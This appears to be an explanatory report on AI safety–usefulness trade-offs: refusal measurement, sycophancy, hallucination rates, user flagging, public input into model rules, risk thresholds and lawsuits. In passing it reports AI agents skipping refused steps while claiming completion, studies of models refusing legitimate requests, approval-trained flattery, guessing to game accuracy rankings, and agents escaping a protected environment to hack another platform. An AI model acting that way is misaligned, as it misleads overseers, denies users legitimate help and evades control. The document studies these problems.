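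Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count refusals differently. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a reply that shuts down even harmless related questions. The second step includes answers that omit key details and answers that decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative. Campbell and colleagues counted vague help as a refusal. Jordan required two automated graders to agree that a reply was a refusal, and recorded blocks by the companies' filters separately. A model could therefore have a very low refusal rate in Jordan's test while a strict filter in the product built on it turned away many users.

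Over-refusal also does more harm when nobody is there to notice it. A student can reword a refused question, but an agent responding to a break-in may skip the refused step and report that the job is done. Campbell and colleagues point out that such agents' instructions usually state that they have authority to investigate threats, the kind of statement that increased refusals in their data.

### Answers that please and answers that are true

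Reliability conflicts with conformity when the correct answer is unwelcome. Developers train models partly on answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right.

Training a chatbot on user approval can reward it for agreeing with people who are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people ask about something they already have an opinion on, and 300 of them are wrong. If the chatbot agrees with them, 80% approve of the answer, and if it corrects them, 40% do. A truthful chatbot would get 680 approvals, while one that always agrees would get 800 but give 300 false answers. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

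This conflict comes mostly from treating immediate approval as a measure of what people value. Most people value honesty too, and someone who lost their savings on a business plan that a chatbot had praised would probably want to change their rating. A developer could have experts rate the answers, or ask users to rate them again a month later.

Some conflicts would remain even with better ratings. A patient who asks what a scan result means may not want to know their chance of surviving five years. Including the figure makes the answer more complete, but leaving it out until the patient asks may be kinder. Doctors disagree about this, and customs differ between countries, so a developer cannot choose between the two answers on accuracy alone.

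### Guessing when the model does not know

People want an answer, but they also want to know when the source is guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measures such guessing with factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the "hallucination rate" as the proportion of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

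According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly in October and had a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore answer about 5 of the remaining 42 wrongly and decline about 37. Reading the 11% as a share of all questions would give 11 errors, more than twice as many.

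Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model, had a rate of 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 50%. The company also gives an overall score, which for the two Gemini models is equal, after rounding, to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, its score of 48 implies the figures in the last row:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
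|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |

Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers but also by far the most wrong ones, so the best model depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer is worth £1 to a deployer and a declined question is worth nothing. Opus 5.5 is the best choice if a wrong answer costs less than about 60p. Carbon is best between 60p and about £4, and Argon is best above £4. Above roughly £23, even Argon's two wrong answers cost more than its 48 right ones are worth, and the deployer should not rely on any of the three models without a check. A deployer could use these break-even points to set risk tiers for factual questions.

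A model with a higher hallucination rate can still give fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's was the month before. But GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, and a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess on. To illustrate with invented accuracy figures, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% makes 25 errors, while one that gets 70 right and has a rate of 59% makes about 18.

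The way developers test models may cause some of the guessing. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and declines the rest. If it guesses instead and gets 4 of the 40 right, its accuracy rises to 64%, so a ranking based only on accuracy would place it higher despite its 36 false answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its main index and the avoidance of wrong guesses a weight of 5%. On that index, the same change would gain the model 0.4 points for accuracy but lose it 5 points for wrong guesses.

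A model can also decline to answer too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. Two smaller models in the same test show that a more cautious model can give just as many right answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects, but Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from Llama declining questions on which Gemma guessed.

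A model can admit ignorance and still make false claims in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist and checked 64 replies in which a model had rightly declined to describe them. Eleven of the replies contained false claims about something related. One model said that the train crash in the question was not widely known, then described another crash in detail.

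### Right once and right every time

A model can be accurate on a single try and still be unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked the models each question several times.

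The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Yet in every task family, each of these models got at least one answer right in four tries, so they were able to do the tasks, but not reliably. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 for the worst.

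The consistent figure usually matters more to a deployer. If an agent gets each step of a task right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake 54% of the time. If its errors cluster on a few kinds of step, it will do better overall, and the deployer can identify those steps and assign them to a person. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A hospital could reasonably let a model read typed notes but not photographs of handwritten drug charts.

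The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The results are better evidence that single tries overstate reliability.

Reliability and security also mostly require the same kind of consistency, so work that makes a model behave the same way every time can help with both. An attacker with 15 attempts needs only one success, so a safeguard that works 97% of the time has the same weakness as an agent that gets 97% of its steps right.

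### Monitoring, privacy and equal access

Security and conformity with social values conflict because it is hard to detect abusers without monitoring other users too. Some of OpenAI's tests for self-harm and violence use conversations in which the danger is apparent only when the messages are read together. The company also uses a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. This could save someone's life, but a person who once mentioned suicidal thoughts may get different answers later because of that disclosure.

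OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, in case the model itself misbehaves. This gives a law firm or clinic some protection from a faulty agent, but less privacy.

Logs can make a system less secure as well as less private. A break-in at a clinic that keeps its conversations for five years could expose about 60 times as many of them as one at a clinic that deletes them after 30 days. A clinic with a shorter retention period could still investigate most abuse if someone reviewed the warnings promptly. It could also keep only the flagged conversations, or limit who can open them. These measures reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because some patterns of abuse take months to appear.

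Identity checks exclude harmless people. Suppose 100,000 people want to use a medical chatbot, 20 of them intend harm, and the company asks everyone for a passport or driving licence. If the check deters 15 of the 20, and 4,000 of the others have neither document, it excludes about 270 harmless people for each harmful one it deters. Poor people and recent migrants are likely to be overrepresented among those 4,000, and they may also have the most trouble seeing a doctor. The company could accept other evidence, such as a letter from an employer or a clinic, but such evidence would be slower to check and easier to forge.

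### Which conflicts are real

If a new method improves one aim without harming the other, the conflict between them probably came from a cruder earlier method. The conflict is real if a harmless user and a dangerous one need exactly the same thing and the system can't tell them apart, as in the games of Mattsson and colleagues described earlier. Most disputes over refusals involve both kinds of conflict.

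Models sometimes refuse requests when doing so brings no security benefit. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of language models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even when there was no separate safety concern. They engaged with the reason not to follow the rule in 57.5% of cases, though this often made no difference to whether they helped. By refusing, the models conformed to the rule but not to the values that would justify breaking it. Deciding that a rule is illegitimate is a serious judgement to leave to a chatbot, but a model that has recognised a justified exception could at least help the user apply for one.

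OpenAI's safe completions are the best-documented attempt to replace the crude method of training models either to answer a request or to refuse it. In OpenAI's earlier models, that choice depended heavily on wording. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off a firework compound from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same facts. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the figures when asked the technical question. Instead, it referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a calculation template without numbers.

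The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a limited answer that stays general, and a refusal that includes an explanation and suggests alternatives. In the second, it tries out replies and receives a reward that depends on both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI also changed the policy against which it judges safety. For illegal acts, the judgment used to depend on whether the user was looking for advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier. The model may now give a broad account of how thieves steal cars, but not practical instructions.

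Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. For each of 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT, between three and five people judged the paired answers:

| | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled comparison: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
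| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence about the method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness and safety that is at least as good. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated the two controlled models equally safe and the new one about half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer to one of these prompts, the grader rated the harm as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3.

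Some of the gains are smaller than they look. On malicious requests, the controlled model's helpfulness rose by more than a point, but a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2. Much of the rise could therefore come from politer and more informative refusals, which are worth having but do not help anyone finish a legitimate task. The model trained with safe completions was also slightly less safe than the other on malicious requests about illegal acts, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

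Later work has kept the idea that a refusal can be useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is also more helpful with legitimate ones, which moves the safety–usefulness frontier outward.

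Such improvements leave something much closer to a real conflict. A licensed pyrotechnician who needs the exact current gets no more from GPT-5's limited answer than a bomber does. Writing the answer more skilfully won't help because both want the figure itself, so the system needs some information about who is asking.

### Stricter rules for some users

One way to use such information is to set a stricter refusal boundary for some users than for others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company trained the model so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, covering a broader range of requests that might have a harmful use.

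Restricting only flagged users can cause far fewer wrong refusals in total than applying a strict rule to everyone. Suppose a million harmless users each make 1,000 requests a year. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests blocks a million of them, or about one per user. If the developer instead wrongly flags 0.1% of the users and the model refuses a fifth of their requests, it refuses 200,000, a fifth as many. But all of those refusals fall on 1,000 people, who lose 200 requests each.

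The fairness objection is based on this concentration of errors. A wrong refusal once a year is only a nuisance, but 200 a year can make a product useless for someone's job. The errors are also unlikely to be random. If flags depend on what people write about, wrong flags will most often affect people whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as security students, toxicologists and journalists who cover terrorism. If flags depend on language or location, whole communities could receive worse service because of what a few members did. To check for these disparities, the developer would have to compare wrong flags across groups, which means collecting information about nationality or religion that many users would rather not give.

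Age-based limits raise the same problem. OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and several other subjects when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the adults. Of the 135 people flagged, 45, or one in three, would be adults. Those adults could prove their age with an identity document, but they would give up some privacy.

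The alternative to flagging users is often a stricter rule for everyone, which treats people equally but makes the product worse for all of them. A developer can make flags fairer by telling people about them, letting them appeal and removing old flags automatically. OpenAI's overview mentions neither the criteria for a flag nor a way to contest one. However, an abuser who learns of a flag can open a new account. An appeal seems worth that risk wherever a flag affects someone's work or health, since it mostly helps people the developer flagged by mistake.

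### A nurse who asks about lethal doses

A nurse might ask a model how much of a common painkiller is lethal because a patient has just admitted to taking a whole packet. Someone who is thinking of suicide might type the same question. Always answering it puts that person in danger, but the nurse goes without help if the model always refuses.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 people who ask a public chatbot this question are at risk, compared with 1 of every 10,000 who ask it in a hospital system that only staff can use. Suppose also that giving the exact figure to a person at risk does, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as giving it to anyone else does good. For every 1,000 questions to the public chatbot, full answers would do 970 units of good and 30,000 units of harm. For every 10,000 questions to the hospital system, they would do 9,999 units of good and 1,000 units of harm. The public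 chatbot should therefore withhold the figure and the hospital system should give it, even though the question and the values are the same in both cases.

| | Public chatbot | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Anyone | Staff who have logged in |
| Answer | The normal maximum dose, the signs of an overdose, and how to get urgent medical help or support in a crisis | Full toxicity information from a reference work that the hospital has approved |
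| Records | Kept briefly, with little about the user | Linked to the employee's account, so that the hospital can investigate misuse |
| Remaining problem | A nurse has to look elsewhere for the figure | An employee may be at risk, or someone may steal a login |

Placing the two systems in different tiers works because hospital users log in and their employer has already checked their professional role, whereas anyone can tell the public chatbot "I'm a nurse." The login also makes logging easier to defend, because staff know about it and already work under similar rules when they open a patient's record. A worried member of the public may not ask at all if the question is recorded under their name.

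The hospital still has to make the answer reliable. A wrong figure could lead a nurse to send a poisoned patient home, a harm far greater than the level at which even the most cautious model in the October comparison stopped being worth using from memory. The system should therefore copy the figure from the reference work, show the source, and decline to answer if it finds nothing. It should also respond to signs of distress no matter who has logged in, since nurses can be suicidal too.

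The tiers work badly for some nurses. A nurse who visits patients at home for a small charity, or who works in a country where few hospitals have such a system, may have only the public chatbot. Its limited answer has to be good enough for that nurse to act on, so the most important part is the phone number of the nearest poison centre.

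## What society expects and who decides how much risk is acceptable

Whether a model conforms to social values depends on what society expects. That can mean what the law requires, what most people say in a poll, what the people affected would want after thinking it over, or what a profession considers good practice.

Suppose the hospital described earlier wants a language model to listen to consultations and write the doctors' notes. In this invented case, the four meanings lead to different decisions:

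| Meaning | What the hospital finds | What it would do on that basis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Law | It may record consultations if it puts up a notice and protects the data | Record every consultation |
| Public opinion | 65% of adults like the idea, because doctors would spend less time typing | Start in every clinic at once |
| Considered values of those affected | Patients of the sexual health clinic, after a day learning where recordings go, accept the notes but want a pause button and same-day deletion | Change the product before using it in that clinic |
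| Professional norms | Doctors ask each patient before recording, and check any note they sign | Let patients refuse, and give doctors time to check |

The hospital has to obey the law, but the law would let it record patients who object. The views of the clinic's patients should count for more than the poll in decisions about deletion, because a leak would hurt the patients and hardly affect most of the poll's respondents. The doctors' norms are useful because they reflect past mistakes. But a profession can also protect its own convenience. If doctors opposed the tool only because it made their work easier to audit, the hospital would have good reason to overrule them.

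### Finding out what people want

The hospital can look up laws and professional codes, but to learn people's opinions and values it has to ask them or watch what they do. Opinion surveys are the quickest method, but their results depend on the answers people can choose from. For *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the options as "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, also let people say they were not sure.

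| | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pew, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% | 63% |
| About right | 27% | 19% |
| Too slow | 8% | 2% |
| Not sure | not reported | 16% |

The two results for "too fast" look the same, but among Pew's respondents who had a view, the figure was 75%. Some people who chose "not sure" might otherwise have chosen an answer other than "too fast", although opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the polls. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which sounds similar but doesn't necessarily mean they were unhappy with the pace.

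A developer could not use any of these answers to decide which release to hold back. AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. People rated each aim separately, so the poll did not measure how much innovation they would give up for more control.

People's views also depend on what they think AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. The study surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff and 5% of US workers expected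 AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

These are forecasts, so they don't show which group would tolerate more risk. They do suggest that a company deciding alone would expect a very different future than the public does, with larger benefits and perhaps larger dangers. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and new evidence could reduce it. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

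Another method is to infer what people want from what they do, which economists call revealed preference. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for £500 more in pay. Ten thousand such workers together receive £5 million for one expected death, and a regulator might use that figure to decide how much to spend on preventing one. The method assumes that the workers know the risk and could find other work. It also covers only people who had a choice. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has shown that they find it worth the risks they know about, but their use doesn't show what risks their neighbours would accept.

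Public deliberation comes closest to measuring people's considered values. An organiser picks perhaps 100 people at random, arranges briefings from experts who disagree, and lets the participants discuss the question for several days before they vote. Participants learn the trade-offs of each option, which they would not learn from a telephone poll. However, whoever writes the briefings can influence the result, and a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points. The sample may also include nobody from a small group that would bear most of the harm, so the hospital should recruit patients from the clinic itself.

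### Public input into a model's written rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare public preferences with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking.

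OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average could hide a dissatisfied minority, because it would be 80% even if a fifth of the people disagreed with every ranking and the rest agreed with all of them.

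OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation.

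OpenAI's staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting others on principle or as impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. Proposals to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed, so participants had the least influence over the limits that users cannot override.

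This caution had some justification, because participants considered each prompt on its own. A person who saw no harm in one persuasive political message might object to a million of them, each tailored to its reader. But OpenAI did not ask participants about the final proposals, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not give its rules enough legitimacy. The exercise is better evidence of where the Spec departs from some people's preferences than of public consent to it.

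OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such work. Anthropic has since published larger studies that were less closely tied to rules. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cost people their jobs, while 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. The answers could help the company choose which harms to study first, but not where to set a limit, because participants did not have to judge a rule or accept a trade-off.

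### A tolerable chance of catastrophe

One survey did ask the public to weigh a chance of catastrophe against benefits. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of 933 Australians. Asked about AI in general, 94% expected it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That is easy to agree with, since the question named no price. Two other questions did:

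- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a 50-year delay had majority support.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying. Since air crashes kill about 150 people a year, this means an average of at least 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That figure is an expected value based on forecasts that put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, whereas the figure for air crashes is a count of actual deaths.

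The comparison is clearer for a single person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed limits for nuclear power that it later applied to other industries. It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The AI figures below assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is spread evenly until 2100:

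| | One person's chance of death in a year |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2% chance | 1 in 3,700 |
| 1% chance | 1 in 7,400 |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5% chance | 1 in 15,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ten flights a year, at Noetel's figure of 1 in 30 million each | 1 in 3,000,000 |

On these assumptions, the Australians who refused a 1% risk were no stricter than a nuclear regulator. Even the 0.5% risk that would remain after a ten-year delay is nearly 70 times the broadly acceptable level. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity rather than all of it, the AI risks would be a tenth as large, and a 5% chance of one would fall within the British limit.

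A limit on the risk to each individual also doesn't account for how many people could die in one accident. The British guidance therefore has a separate criterion for single sites, under which a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable. An engineer could check a design against this limit, at least roughly. OpenAI's 2026 framework uses nearly the same number of deaths to define a systemic risk, but the definition sets no maximum probability, so two people could agree that a model poses a systemic risk and still disagree about whether to release it.

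### The case against companies deciding alone

Developers set most capability thresholds themselves, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument that they may not do this alone has four premises:

1. A release can harm people who never agreed to the risk, including people who do not use the model.
2. The company earns money from the release but would bear only part of a very large loss.
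3. All companies' risks fall on the same public, so limits that each seem low can add up to a high total.
4. Nobody should have sole power to set a limit on the risk to other people if they profit from setting it high.

If all four are true, someone who answers to the people at risk must have a say in the limit.

The second premise can hold without bad intentions. Suppose a company worth £100 billion can earn £500 million from a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion, so the release is a net loss for society. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only £100 million, and it expects to gain £400 million overall. Insurers could normally correct this by charging the company for the whole risk. But according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations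 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophe might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

Every company can stay within its own risk limit while the public faces a much higher total risk. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the risks are independent, the public faces about a 1% chance each year and nearly 10% over a decade.

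Consent is harder to apply, because requiring everyone's agreement would forbid nearly all technology. Governments license cars, for example, without asking every pedestrian. The usual substitute for individual consent is a public body that voters can hold to account. This substitute is imperfect for language models, because a model released in California can harm someone in Kenya who has no vote in California.

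Companies can reply that they know their systems best, which is a good reason to have them measure the risk. But knowing how large a risk is does not give anyone a special claim to decide how much is acceptable. An aircraft engineer can estimate a wing's failure rate better than any passenger, but passengers still have a say in what rate is acceptable. In practice the two tasks are hard to separate, because the company that measures the risk also knows what result would let it release the model.

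Another reply is that public bodies are slow. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity less than four weeks after suspecting it, while the European Commission has proposed postponing some of the AI Act's rules by more than a year. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by setting limits in advance, letting companies apply them to each model and checking their work. If a model posed a kind of harm that nobody had foreseen, the company would probably still have to act first.

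A limit on risk can be too strict, because withholding benefits is also a harm. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, cutting its likelihood from 5% to 0.5% saves 36 million expected lives. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if the ten-year delay in Noetel's question also postponed a complete cure by ten years, about 100 million more people would die of cancer. The delay would still be worth it if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because it would then save 360 million expected lives. The possibility of overly strict limits doesn't support leaving the choice to companies, because a company's revenue depends on what customers will pay for, which may have little to do with how many lives a model saves.

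For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to judge 98 statements, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. The public also seems sceptical of companies. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, and 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*.

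The argument for giving outsiders a say is much weaker when the harms are minor. If a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, the people it misleads chose to use it and can easily recover, and similar errors by other restaurants' chatbots do not add up to a disaster. Companies can reasonably set their own limits in the lowest risk tiers, but outsiders need a say in the highest tiers, where the harm reaches people who had no choice.

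### Asking a court to enforce expectations

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Associated Press, *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, 2026). President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Congress had not regulated them. The nonprofits were in effect asking a court to enforce a public expectation that Congress had not made law.

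They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
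- releasing systems that break into other people's computers;
- releasing systems that their developers could lose control of.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public's health or enjoyment.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs have two main kinds of evidence. The first is a series of incidents, including one in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to notice. The second is statements by executives. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

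A court can use the incidents more easily than the executives' warnings, because hacking is already illegal and the harm has already happened. The warnings suggest that the companies knew of a serious danger, but they don't establish how much danger the law permits. The plaintiffs call the odds "intolerably high", and most of Noetel's respondents would surely agree, but a judge needs a legal standard and cannot take one from a survey. If plaintiffs can use frank estimates as evidence to help shut a company down, executives will be more careful about giving them, and the public will know less about the danger.

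Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The four premises support something close to this, since OpenAI could continue but would no longer decide alone. Eight more states sued in October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would then have to decide whose values count.

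In mid-November, Florida's motion was still pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies could therefore face legal action both for going ahead and for agreeing with rivals to stop, which is a practical reason for a public body to set any limit that applies to all of them.

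### When the majority is unjust

Suppose 70% of a town's 10,000 adults want the council's housing assistant to stop helping refugees apply for homes, although the law entitles the refugees to apply. The council should consider how much each person stands to lose as well as how many people hold each view. Most of the 7,000 people in the majority do not need a council home and lose nothing when a refugee applies, while a hundred refugee families could end up on the street. If conformity meant agreeing with the majority, the assistant would have to turn the refugees away. But the majority cannot accept a risk on the refugees' behalf, just as a company cannot accept one on behalf of the public.

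The case is harder if parliament then removes the entitlement, because the law and majority opinion now agree. The council has to follow the law on who gets a home. The assistant could still tell refugees truthfully what the law is, how to appeal and where to find emergency shelter. The developer could also refuse to supply a system for turning people away.

A developer that refuses is putting its own judgement above a legislature's, and many people would object to giving companies that power. The refusal is easier to defend if it protects a widely recognised right, such as freedom from discrimination, and the developer announces it. Secretly programming the assistant to approve refugees' applications would be much worse, even in a good cause, because nobody outside the company could see the decision or challenge it.

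### Two countries with opposed rules

Suppose a developer sells a homework assistant in two countries that once fought a war. One country has made it a crime to call a massacre in that war a genocide, and the other has made it a crime to deny that it was one. The assistant cannot legally give the same verdict on the massacre in both countries.

The developer could have the assistant give pupils in both countries the date, the estimated number of deaths and the surviving evidence, and use the word "genocide" only where it is legal. In the country that bans the word, the assistant should say that the law limits its answer. If the law there also required the assistant to deny the massacre, the developer would do better to drop the subject or withdraw from the country than to have the assistant lie to children. With a downloadable model, the developer cannot control what pupils in each country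 see, so each school's supplier would have to add the local rule.

Countries can set separate rules for history answers because a bad answer does most of its harm in the country that chose the rule. Separate rules fail for harms that cross borders. If one country accepts a 1% yearly chance of a model-assisted epidemic and its neighbour accepts only 0.01%, an epidemic that starts in the first country can still kill people in the second. The stricter country is then exposed to the higher risk its neighbour accepts, and can change that only by persuading the neighbour to adopt a common limit.

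## How staged deployment works as an experiment

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can find out whether a system stays within it. That takes both tests before release and evidence from real use. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, with conditions to meet before each new step.

A slow launch is not necessarily an experiment. A company that gives a new model to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone, will limit the damage from an obvious fault but may learn little else. To learn more, it needs five things. The hospital described earlier might plan a trial of its letter-writing model like this:

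| Element | The hospital's plan |
|---|---|
| A stated question | Do more letters with serious mistakes reach patients when the model drafts them? |
| A measure | Senior doctors check 500 letters from each group without knowing who wrote them |
| A comparison group | Wards, chosen at random, where doctors still write the letters |
| A gate fixed beforehand | Expand if the model's letters are no worse, wait if the result is unclear, withdraw the model if a wrong letter injures anyone |
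| A way back | Doctors keep their old templates and can return to them the same day |

Without the comparison group, the hospital might blame the model for mistakes that doctors also make. Without the gate, managers who have already paid for the system could choose whichever measure makes it look good. If they looked at ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

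### From replayed tasks to general release

Large developers commonly use some version of five stages, which expose more people as they go on.

In a replay, the developer runs a new model on tasks that people gave an older one. Nobody acts on the results, so a bad answer does no harm, and the developer can run many thousands of tasks. But the people who set the tasks can't react to the new answers, so the developer can find out that the model flatters users but not whether the flattery leads someone to quit their job.

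During internal use, employees work with the model for weeks and run into faults that appear only in long projects. But employees tend to know what models get wrong, and few resemble a lonely teenager or a worried patient. Internal use also carries risks if the model is good at hacking. OpenAI therefore required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and at first restricted its use within the company.

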